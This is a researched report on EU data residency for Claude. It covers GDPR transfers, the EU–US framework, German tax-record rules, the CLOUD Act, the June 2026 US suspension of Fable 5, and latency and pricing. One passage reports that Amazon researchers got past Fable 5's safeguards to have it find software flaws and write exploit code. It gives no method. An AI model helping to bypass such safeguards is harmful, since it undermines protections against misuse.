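The phrase "our data stays in Europe" runs together legal questions that have different answers:

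| Question | What decides it | What EU inference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does personal data leave the EU? | The GDPR | Claude can answer without sending the request abroad |
| Must the company keep certain records in a particular place? | National law, such as the German tax code | It usually satisfies the German rule |
| Who can be ordered to hand over the data? | The laws that bind the provider, including US law | Very little |

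### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR lets companies send personal data outside the EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if they meet certain conditions. Anthropic's compliance page lists "regional processing within EU/EEA" beside the GDPR, which could give a buyer the impression that the law requires data to stay in the region.

Some duties apply wherever the data is processed. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the contract with a data processor must require it to keep the data secure, get permission before using subprocessors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The customer also needs a lawful basis for using the data, so a hospital that has no right to put patient records into Claude still has no right to do so if the data is hosted in Frankfurt.

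If the data leaves the EEA, the customer also needs a legal basis for the transfer. The simplest is an adequacy decision, which *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes as the EU's formal finding that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Companies can then send data there without further authorisation.

For countries without such a decision, many companies use standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission has approved and which the sender and recipient add to their contract. The sender must also assess whether the other country's law would stop the recipient from following them. Corporate groups can use approved internal rules instead. The law also allows exceptions for necessary transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel abroad, but these are a poor fit for an insurer that sends Claude thousands of letters a day.

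### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's current adequacy decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It covers only American organisations that have joined and publicly promised to follow its rules. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) put the number at more than 3,700 in November. A buyer should look up its own processor on the US Department of Commerce's list, because AWS's membership wouldn't cover Anthropic.

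The EU's Court of Justice annulled the framework's two predecessors, one in 2015 and the other in 2020, in cases brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. It found that neither dealt adequately with American intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data.

#### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision as well. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the court ruled on his arguments without addressing whether he was entitled to sue.

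Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing judges of the US Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, don't make it independent enough.
- That court isn't a tribunal "previously established by law".
- US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or another independent authority.
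- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for which they may do so.

The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. It had struck down both earlier decisions on the United States, as an observer quoted by Euronews (2025) noted. That record is a reason for caution, but the US strengthened its safeguards after the second ruling, and the General Court found them sufficient.

#### The Slaughter ruling

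A second threat to the framework came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and the GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a country has an independent data protection authority.

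A month later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked the Commission to look into the matter. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), pointed out that the 2023 decision explicitly relies on the old limits on dismissing FTC members. Schrems's organisation, noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw it in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*.

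Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it for the US government, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and had a duty to. He added that a complaint normally goes to the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration before it reaches the FTC. This is a good argument that little has changed in practice so far, but it doesn't resolve the legal objection that the president could now remove a commissioner who enforced the rules against his wishes.

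Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) suggests that the president could fix the problem with an executive order restoring the FTC's independence in data protection. The review court that Latombe is challenging already rests on an executive order. The article rates the chances of such a fix as low, partly because Trump had already removed the Democratic members of the bodies that oversee US intelligence. Those members say he broke the earlier order.

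Latombe's appeal may not settle any of this, since the General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a separate challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not filed it by mid-November. The Commission itself can also suspend, amend or repeal the decision. It was still assessing the ruling, and the next scheduled evaluation is in 2027.

#### Whether standard clauses are a safe backup

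Companies can lawfully rely on the framework for now, but it's still sensible to also have standard clauses in the contract. According to Duball, Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, said that *Slaughter* mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and doesn't affect the clauses.

She is probably right about *Slaughter*, because the clauses don't depend on the FTC in the same way. The Latombe appeal is a bigger risk to them. A company that uses the clauses must still assess US surveillance law, and it will usually rely on the same review court and the same limits on bulk collection. If the Court of Justice found those safeguards inadequate, the clauses would remain valid, but many companies would have to redo their assessments, and the results might be unfavourable.

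### What EU inference saves a customer

Suppose the insurer in Lyon uses Opus 5 through the EU profile, with data retention set to `none`. The insurer doesn't need to have a legal basis for sending the claimant's letter outside the EEA, or to assess foreign surveillance law for that step. It also doesn't have to tell claimants that Claude will process their letters abroad. If the Court of Justice annulled the US framework, the insurer could carry on as before.

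Processing in Europe by a European subsidiary doesn't become a transfer just because its parent company is American, according to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on transfers (05/2021). The guidelines also advise customers to consider which foreign laws apply to the parent before choosing a processor. Remote access from the United States does count as a transfer, so the insurer should ask whether AWS support staff outside Europe could ever see its files.

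Global inference requires more paperwork than many buyers expect, because the US framework covers only the United States. The insurer has to check that its contract with AWS provides a legal basis for every other country outside the EEA where AWS may process the letter. Fable customers in Europe can't avoid this check, because AWS offers them no narrower option.

Even with EU inference, the insurer still needs the processor contract and a lawful reason to use the letters, and it must answer claimants who ask for a copy of their data. If the use is likely to be risky for claimants, the insurer must also assess that risk beforehand.

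### Invoices and the German tax code

Unlike the GDPR, some national laws require records to be kept in a particular place. Section 146 of the German tax code requires companies to keep their books and other required records in Germany. Cornelißen argues that this is a stronger reason than data protection to choose an EU Region, and his argument is reasonable for companies that let Claude do their bookkeeping.

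The law makes an exception for electronic books, which a company can move to another EU country without asking permission as long as the tax authorities can still get full access to the data. A finance ministry amendment published by Bavaria's tax office (Bayerisches Landesamt für Steuern, 2024) refers to moving electronic books to "one or more" foreign states. That wording suits EU Geo inference, which may use machines in six countries.

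The company needs permission to move even part of its records outside the EU. FIM Portal's *Verlagerung der elektronischen Buchführung ins Ausland Bewilligung* (2024), a German government guide to the procedure, says the application must give the exact location of the data-processing system and the name and address of any outside operator. The company must report later changes of location without delay. Each company in a group must apply separately, and records that matter for both tax and customs need two applications. The customs office charges nothing and takes three to four weeks on average.

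The authorities can withdraw permission if the arrangement interferes with taxation, and the company must then bring the data back immediately. A company that fails to report the location can be fined between €2,500 and €250,000.

#### Which uses of Claude are covered

A coding assistant normally falls outside the rule because source code isn't an accounting record. An agent that processes invoices is more likely to fall under it, depending largely on what the agent does and where the results end up.

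Cornelißen applies the rule only to material that counts as a record and remains stored in the system. KPMG's *Relocation of accounting abroad* interprets it more broadly, saying it may also affect activities such as assigning an invoice to an account, entering it in the books or scanning a receipt. KPMG appears to describe the law before the EU exception, but the exception changed the countries for which permission is needed, and there is no obvious reason why it would have changed what counts as bookkeeping.

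| What Claude does for a German company | Does section 146 apply? |
|---|---|
| Writes and tests code for the company's website | No |
| Summarises a few invoices for a manager, who then deletes the summary | Probably not |
| Suggests an account for each invoice, and the company's own system in Germany stores the entry | Unclear, and KPMG's broader reading could cover it |
| Makes entries in the books or stores the company's only copy of its invoices | Yes |

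What a tool is used for matters more than its name. A coding assistant is doing bookkeeping, for example, if a developer connects it to the live accounting database and lets it correct entries.

A wholesaler in Hamburg, for example, might have an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and makes the entries. On Bedrock's EU profile, it can run the agent from Frankfurt without applying to the tax office. If it switched to Global inference and the tax office treated the agent's work as bookkeeping, the company would need permission. It would have trouble filling in the form because AWS chooses a location for each request, so it couldn't give an exact one.

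Anthropic's own API stores data only in the United States, so an agent that left invoices or accounting records in an Anthropic workspace would be keeping them outside the EU. According to *Foreign bookkeeping*, by the tax firm PSP, companies also need permission for VAT purposes to store incoming and outgoing invoices electronically outside the EU.

Microsoft Copilot also needs care, because its EU Data Boundary includes Norway and Switzerland. Neither is an EU member, so the German exception doesn't cover them.

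The wholesaler can reduce the uncertainty by keeping the original invoices and all entries in its own system in Germany and using Claude only to read invoices and suggest entries, so that Claude's output isn't the official record. The company should still ask its tax adviser about the "unclear" row before it uses a model that may run outside the EU, since the fine is large and a letter from the tax office would settle the matter.

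### Who can be ordered to hand over data

In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court. Before the court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 and settled the question in the government's favour.

The key provision is section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, which requires a provider to disclose data "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether it is "located within or outside of the United States" (GovInfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The requirement therefore still covers data held in a Frankfurt data centre if an American provider controls it.

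The provision extends existing disclosure duties to data stored abroad, but officials must still meet the conditions attached to those duties. For example, under section 2703, as published by GovInfo, US authorities need a warrant to get the contents of messages that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less.

AWS's European customers usually sign contracts with its company in Luxembourg. That doesn't necessarily protect them, because American courts can treat data held by a subsidiary as under the parent's control.

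An order is only useful if the provider has something to hand over. For Claude, that depends mostly on who operates the service and how long they keep the text:

| Route | Who could be ordered to disclose prompts and answers | What they would normally have |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Opus 5 with retention set to `none` | AWS | Nothing after the answer, except logs or files the customer stores on AWS |
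| Bedrock, Fable under the standard rule | AWS | Up to 30 days of prompts and answers |
| Anthropic's API and apps | Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic retains |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic retains, while AWS has billing and audit records |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Whatever Google retains or the customer stores there |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic retains |
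| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, and Microsoft for content on Azure | Whatever either company retains |
| Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft, and Anthropic if it has a copy | The customer's stored conversations and anything Anthropic retains |

On Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts, so it has nothing to disclose, but AWS is also an American company and is still subject to the law. On Foundry, as InfoQ notes, the law applies to Anthropic directly because it handles the data and is based in the United States. Every route in the table depends on at least one American company. Even with AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a buyer would have to ask how much control the American parent keeps.

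Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court order doesn't by itself justify a disclosure unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. AWS could therefore receive an American order to hand over a French customer's data and face a claim in France if it complied. The customer can't count on AWS to resolve that conflict in the customer's favour.

The CLOUD Act deals with criminal investigations. Intelligence agencies use other laws, which were the ones at issue in the Schrems cases. EU inference may help slightly more against intelligence collection. Latombe's appeal objects to the bulk collection of data on its way from the EU to the United States, and a request that never crosses the Atlantic is less exposed to that. It is still not immune, because American intelligence law can also require American companies to help.

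### How far AWS's safeguards help

AWS tells customers who worry about the CLOUD Act that it challenges orders that are too broad or conflict with local law, that customers can encrypt their data, and that disclosures are extremely rare. These points are relevant, but each safeguard protects something different.

AWS can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order. Unless the law forbids it, AWS can also tell the customer, who can then object too. An American judge makes the final decision on either objection.

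AWS began reporting in 2020 how many requests had led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. In 2025, it said there had been none. This is good evidence that the risk is small for an ordinary European company, but weaker evidence for one that interests American investigators. The law also restricts what companies may reveal about secret national security orders, so the published figure may be incomplete.

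Encryption protects stored files well. If the insurer encrypts its logs and controls the key outside AWS, AWS would produce unreadable data if ordered to hand them over. If AWS manages the key, the protection depends on AWS being unable or unwilling to use it.

Encryption can't protect a prompt in the same way while Claude is working on it. The model breaks the text into tokens, turns them into numbers and calculates which token should come next. If the text were encrypted, the model would be working with meaningless characters. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are much too slow for a model of Claude's size. AWS's machines must therefore decrypt the letter before Claude can summarise it, even if the insurer encrypted it on the way there and encrypts the summary afterwards.

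**Isolated hardware.** AWS designs its servers so that its employees can't log in and read the memory in which customers' work runs. During those seconds, this should protect the letter from a curious engineer, another customer or Anthropic's staff. It also means that if AWS received an order the next day, there would be no copy to find because the contents of the memory would be gone.

The customer is trusting AWS's own design, and AWS can change the software. An order to record future prompts would be closer to a wiretap than an order for stored records, so it would raise different legal questions. Isolated hardware makes access to prompts harder, but AWS remains under American jurisdiction.

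A European customer can reduce the risk of disclosure more by storing less data than by changing Region. The insurer could use a model that permits `none`, leave full-text logging off unless it needs it, and delete old files. If it needs logs, it should encrypt them with a key that AWS can't use. For the few organisations that won't accept even the remaining risk, Cornelißen suggests a European provider or a model on the customer's own hardware, which in practice means giving up Claude. Running Claude in their own building through AWS wouldn't be enough, because AWS would still operate it.

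American jurisdiction also gives Washington some power to stop the service altogether, which is a separate risk from disclosure.

### Requests from London and Zurich

The United Kingdom and Switzerland are outside the EU and the EEA, so the GDPR treats them as third countries. The European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Switzerland in 2000 and renewed the United Kingdom's in December 2025, so a French company can send personal data to London or Zurich without standard contractual clauses. Its records should still mention the transfer.

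Most EU customers of Bedrock won't need to rely on this, because the EU profile doesn't send requests from EU Regions to London or Zurich. It can send British and Swiss requests into the EU, but this doesn't usually create a transfer problem because both countries' laws recognise EU members' data protection as adequate.

Britain and Switzerland each have their own data-transfer arrangement with the United States, linked to the scheme that American companies join for the EU framework. If the EU framework collapsed, the other two arrangements wouldn't automatically end, but they would probably come under pressure.

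The difference between EU and non-EU Regions matters most to a company that wants to use Opus 5.5 in a single Region. In early November, the only European Region that allowed this was London. A German company could choose London under the GDPR because of the adequacy decision. But if its agent kept the company's books there, the company would first have to apply to the German tax office.

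## The US restrictions of June 2026 on foreign access to Claude

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. European customers lost access to both whichever AWS Region they used, but all other Claude models kept working.

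The main events were:

- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.
- On 11 and 12 June, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior US officials about Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- On 12 June, Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, or 11:21 p.m. in Paris, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
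- On 13 June, at 3:26 a.m. in Paris, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has a copy of the notice.
- On 26 June, the government allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed off.
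- On 30 June, the government withdrew the controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own apps and API, and Classmethod got an answer from it on Bedrock.

### What the government ordered

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. The rule applied both to an insurer in Lyon and to a French engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

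Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared this could happen with Anthropic's models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the order covered every country, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

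Lutnick didn't explain in his letter what had prompted the fear. Anthropic later said it was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model find several software flaws. For one flaw, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim more easily.

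Amazon therefore helped trigger the shutdown of a product it sells. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

#### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software or technical information that someone sends abroad or shows to a foreigner. A company in Munich that uses Fable does so only by sending a question and getting an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is an export, since the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can acquire some of the technology without seeing it, by training its own model on a huge number of Claude's answers.

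Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked this power. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the government's legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

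A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never settle the question. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that the same thing could happen again unless Congress legislates.

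### What European customers lost and when they got it back

Companies that used Opus 4.6 through Bedrock's EU profile could carry on as before, as could users of Opus 4.8, the newest Opus model at the time. The disruption was worst for companies that had moved to Fable 5 in its first three days and for the few European organisations with access to Mythos.

The clearest evidence that the Region made no difference is Stockholm, where AWS had offered Fable 5 at launch but still cut off access. American customers also lost access, though some reports suggest otherwise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, wrote that Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone outside the United States.

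The restrictions also applied to close US allies. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article also lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access. ENISA may not have had access, however, because the same article reports that Anthropic was still discussing it with the agency a few days earlier.

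European Bedrock customers may have waited longer than Americans for Fable 5 to return. In Classmethod's test on 1 July, the US profile worked, but the Global profile returned a server error on all three attempts from Virginia. If European Regions were already limited to Global inference by then, as they were in November, a company in Frankfurt may have had no way to use the model through Bedrock on the first day.

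Before the model returned, Anthropic added a filter that stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models for testing, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may make another sudden order less likely, because officials will know more about a model before its release. But they don't guarantee Europeans advance notice of one, and they give the US government a larger role before a launch.

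### How Brussels and Vienna responded

The European Commission's first response was restrained. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Euronews reported, and that the Commission was studying the effect on European users. He also saw the episode as a reason for Europe to rely less on foreign technology. A day later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission then raised the matter with the White House.

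In a letter to Virkkunen that the Austrian government released on 28 June, Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, proposed that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but didn't explain how the move would work. He admitted that people would doubt it was possible.

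Neither Virkkunen nor Anthropic has publicly accepted the idea. Anthropic didn't immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. On 14 July, its representative Donny Greenberg appeared before a European Parliament committee that had asked for the company's head of public policy. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Greenberg said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a lasting framework and welcomed cooperation with European institutions. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak still concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

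### Whether hosting Anthropic in Europe would have helped

"Hosting Anthropic" could mean anything from adding a few servers in Frankfurt to opening a new headquarters in Vienna. The table shows what each arrangement would probably have achieved in June.

| Arrangement | Would it have kept Fable 5 running? |
|---|---|
| AWS runs Claude on servers in Europe | No. AWS cut off access in every Region |
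| Anthropic or AWS keeps a copy of the weights in Europe | No. Both companies would still have had to obey the order |
| A European subsidiary of Anthropic runs the service | Almost certainly not. The order covered transfers to and within Europe, and the American parent had to comply |
| An independent European company runs its own copy of the weights | Possibly, at considerable legal risk |
| The model or the customer is exempt from US export controls | Yes, but a European address doesn't provide this |

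Keeping the weights in Europe could even have weakened Anthropic's legal position. It is doubtful that answering a question from Munich is an export, but sending a complete copy of the model to Frankfurt almost certainly is. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the order also required a licence to move copies already abroad to another foreign country or to transfer them within the same country.

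The independent company is the only hard case. Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, so a European firm that already had the weights could have argued that the order didn't bind it. But the Commerce Department could have sent that firm a letter too, and Anthropic could have withheld updates and support. Anthropic would also have had to trust another company with its most valuable and dangerous model, which it has little reason to do.

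Moving the headquarters wouldn't free the existing models from US restrictions either, because Anthropic would first have to take them out of the United States. A later model that a European company trained in Europe would have a better chance of avoiding the restrictions, though US rules can reach some foreign products that depend on American technology. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* describes Anthropic as unlikely to want to move, given its ties to the US government and the risk of retaliation.

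The best argument for European hosting is that it could give Europe bargaining power. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build models as good as Fable. He suggests in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe secure access through contracts, tie these to investment in data centres, and back them with credible trade threats. American AI companies need European revenue to cover their high computing costs, and a US government might hesitate to strand billions of dollars' worth of their machines in Aragon or Frankfurt.

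That could matter in a long dispute, but it probably wouldn't have restored Fable any sooner in June, when the government refused even Britain and ended the controls only after it was satisfied with Anthropic's safeguards. Separate European hosting could also make it easier for a future order to target only Europe. The June shutdown hurt Americans too, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift it. If AWS could switch off Europe alone, fewer American customers would have a reason to complain.

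European hosting would therefore have changed nothing for customers in June. It may still be worth having because of the laws on personal data and tax records, but a company can't count on it to keep a model available.

### How a customer can prepare

A customer can't prevent another order, but it can decide in advance what its software will do if a model disappears overnight.

A company first needs to find out where it uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for indirect uses as well, such as sales software or coding tools that call Claude. Some of these products switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could depend on Fable without having chosen it.

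#### An older Claude model

Using more than one model is the cheapest precaution, and it would have worked in June. If the bank in Dublin uses Fable for its analysts and Opus 5 for loan files, a similar order would stop the analysts' work but not the work on loan files. The analysts could then move to Opus 5.

The bank should test this beforehand. It could block Fable with an access rule for an hour and see which programs fail, whether the replacement gives usable answers, and whether its other access rules allow the switch. It shouldn't rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to Opus, because that is for requests that Fable's safety filter has blocked.

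Switching to an older model won't help if the government restricts every Claude model. If officials base the next restriction on capability, a fallback close to Fable, such as Opus 5.5, may be more likely to be restricted than a weaker one.

#### A second supplier

A second supplier protects a company from this kind of suspension only if it offers a different model. Anthropic suspended Fable on every cloud, so a company that bought it from both AWS and Google would have lost it on both.

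OpenAI would have been a useful backup for much of June, but it shares some of the political risk. On 26 June, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A European supplier such as France's Mistral is less exposed to US government decisions. Its models may be good enough to sort letters or summarise documents, although Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that the company had "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

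#### An open-weight fallback

A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where nobody can switch it off remotely. The company has to pay for hardware and staff, and it loses much of the benefit if it rents machines from an American cloud provider instead.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Decoder warns that relying on them replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, since the developers could change their licences or stop releasing their best models. This is a serious problem for a company that always needs the latest model, but it matters less for an emergency backup, because a copy the company has already downloaded will keep working, normally under its original licence. The company should download and test the model in advance, and check it for security problems as it would any other software.

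#### Exit terms

No contract can make AWS or Anthropic defy a US order, so the customer should negotiate over money and data instead. It should ask for:

- prompt notice of any suspension, including the models and Regions it covers
- a refund or credit for prepaid capacity it can't use, and a reduction in any minimum spending commitment
- the right to end the contract without a penalty if the suspension lasts longer than an agreed period
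- access to its files, logs and saved instructions in a format that other services can use, even during a suspension

Small customers may have to accept standard terms, but they can avoid long commitments to a single model and keep their own copies of instructions and test cases.

Greenberg Traurig also recommends a compliance review before a company moves work to another model, and a record of when access stopped and what replaced it. The review is much easier to do before the company loses access. If the Dublin bank waits until it loses Fable on a Friday night, it will have to check a new supplier's contract, storage location and retention rules while its analysts wait, and somebody may be tempted to skip those checks.

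## Measuring latency, capacity and price

A Claude request that travels from Frankfurt to Virginia and back takes about a tenth of a second longer than one that stays in Frankfurt. Claude usually needs several seconds to write an answer, so most users won't notice. They are more likely to notice a shortage of free machines, which can add seconds. On Bedrock, customers pay about 10% more to keep their requests in Europe.

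### Where the time goes

The time between sending a request and receiving the last word of the answer has four parts:

> total time = network delay + queue + time to read the prompt + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second)

The network delay, or round trip, is the time data takes to travel to the machine and back. The queue is the wait until a machine has room. Claude then reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a long contract takes longer than a short question. It writes the answer one token at a time. If Claude reasons before it answers, the reasoning tokens count as output too, even if the user never sees them.

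Most chat software displays the answer as Claude writes it. Distance delays the first word but doesn't slow down the rest, because the text arrives as a continuous stream.

Hats Network's *Frankfurt, Germany → Ashburn, USA RTT* (2026) gives an average round-trip time of 80.7 milliseconds (ms) in August between Frankfurt and Ashburn, a Virginia town with many data centres. Light in a glass fibre needs at least 64.3 ms to cover that distance both ways, so better equipment can't reduce the delay much. Microsoft measured median round-trip times of 90 to 94 ms between its Frankfurt-area region and its two Virginia regions in June 2025. AWS has its own network, but the distance is about the same. AWS customers can look up the delay between its Regions in a tool called Infrastructure Performance.

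Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, measured Opus 5's writing speed at 57 to 59 tokens a second, depending on the provider. The examples below use rounded figures of 90 ms and 60 tokens a second.

| Task | Time to write | Added by distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of 500 tokens | 8.3 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 1.1% |
| A voice reply of 40 tokens | 0.67 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 13.5% |
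| The same voice reply from a faster model, at 114 tokens a second | 0.35 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 25.6% |
| An agent that makes 40 calls in sequence, with 500 tokens each | 5 minutes 33 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 1.1% |
| The same agent with 100 tokens per call | 67 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 5.4% |

The table leaves out time spent waiting in the queue and processing the prompt, so distance accounts for an even smaller share of the actual total time.

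Distance matters most for voice applications. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends Haiku 5.5 for voice agents and live support. The speed in the third row is for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, and comes from Dataconomy's *Claude 4.5 Haiku (Reasoning)*. A faster model generates its reply in less time, so the same network delay makes up a larger share of the caller's wait.

The agent's delay grows with the number of calls, but so does the time Claude spends writing. The percentage that distance adds to the total time therefore depends on how much Claude writes in each call. It is higher for an agent that mostly issues short commands than for one that drafts long documents.

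Global inference can also send requests farther than Virginia. On Microsoft's network, the round trip from the Frankfurt area takes 158 ms to California, 219 ms to Tokyo and 247 ms to Sydney. Forty calls to Sydney would add about ten seconds.

### What published tests show

There appears to be only one public test that compares Claude's routing options from a European Region. In April 2026, the author of *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测*, a hands-on guide in Chinese, sent the same short question to Sonnet 4.6 from six AWS Regions, 30 times for each option. These are the median results for Frankfurt:

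| Option | Time to first data | Time to full answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU profile | 0.77 seconds | 2.47 seconds |
| Global profile | 0.95 seconds | 2.79 seconds |

Global inference took about 0.18 seconds longer to start, twice the round trip to Virginia. The author thought Bedrock had probably sent the requests to the United States but didn't check the log field that shows where they ran. A more distant Region or a short queue could explain the rest of the delay. The gap widened to 0.32 seconds by the end of the answer, which distance alone shouldn't cause. The answers may have differed in length, or the machines may have generated text at different speeds.

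The test is too small to settle much. It used one question, and the article reports 1,260 calls, twice the number its own description implies. It also doesn't compare results by hour, so it can't show what happens during busy hours in Europe. Still, a difference of a few tenths of a second is consistent with the formula.

AWS reports that routing within Europe added "single to double-digit milliseconds" of delay in its own tests. Its figures for Zurich range from 5 ms (Milan) to 29 ms (Spain), with Frankfurt at 7 ms. When AWS introduced cross-Region inference in 2024, it said that Bedrock favours the source Region when possible, in which case routing adds no distance. A company would therefore gain little speed by choosing In-Region inference over the EU profile.

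Differences between providers can be larger than the delay from crossing the Atlantic. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 4.5 a 10,000-token prompt with reasoning turned off and asked for 500 tokens:

| Provider | Time to first token | Tokens per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.91 seconds | 47 | 11.48 seconds |
| Anthropic | 1.09 seconds | 48 | 11.55 seconds |
| Microsoft Azure | 1.34 seconds | 49 | 11.48 seconds |
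| Amazon Bedrock | 1.65 seconds | 50 | 11.65 seconds |

Bedrock took 0.74 seconds longer than Google to start responding, a gap about eight times the network round trip to Virginia. It then generated text slightly faster, so the total response times were within 0.2 seconds of each other.

Reasoning makes a far bigger difference. In one comparison by Artificial Analysis, users running Opus 5 at maximum effort waited 54 seconds for the first word of the answer from Anthropic and 97 seconds from Bedrock. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* appears to show waits of 40 and 57 seconds by late October. For a customer who finds Claude slow, a lower effort setting is worth trying before a change of Region.

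These figures may not describe the EU profile. Bedrock and Anthropic have the same cost per task in the October comparison, so the firm probably tested Bedrock at its cheaper Global price. No public European measurement appears to cover Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or any 5.5 model, or to compare In-Region inference with the EU profile.

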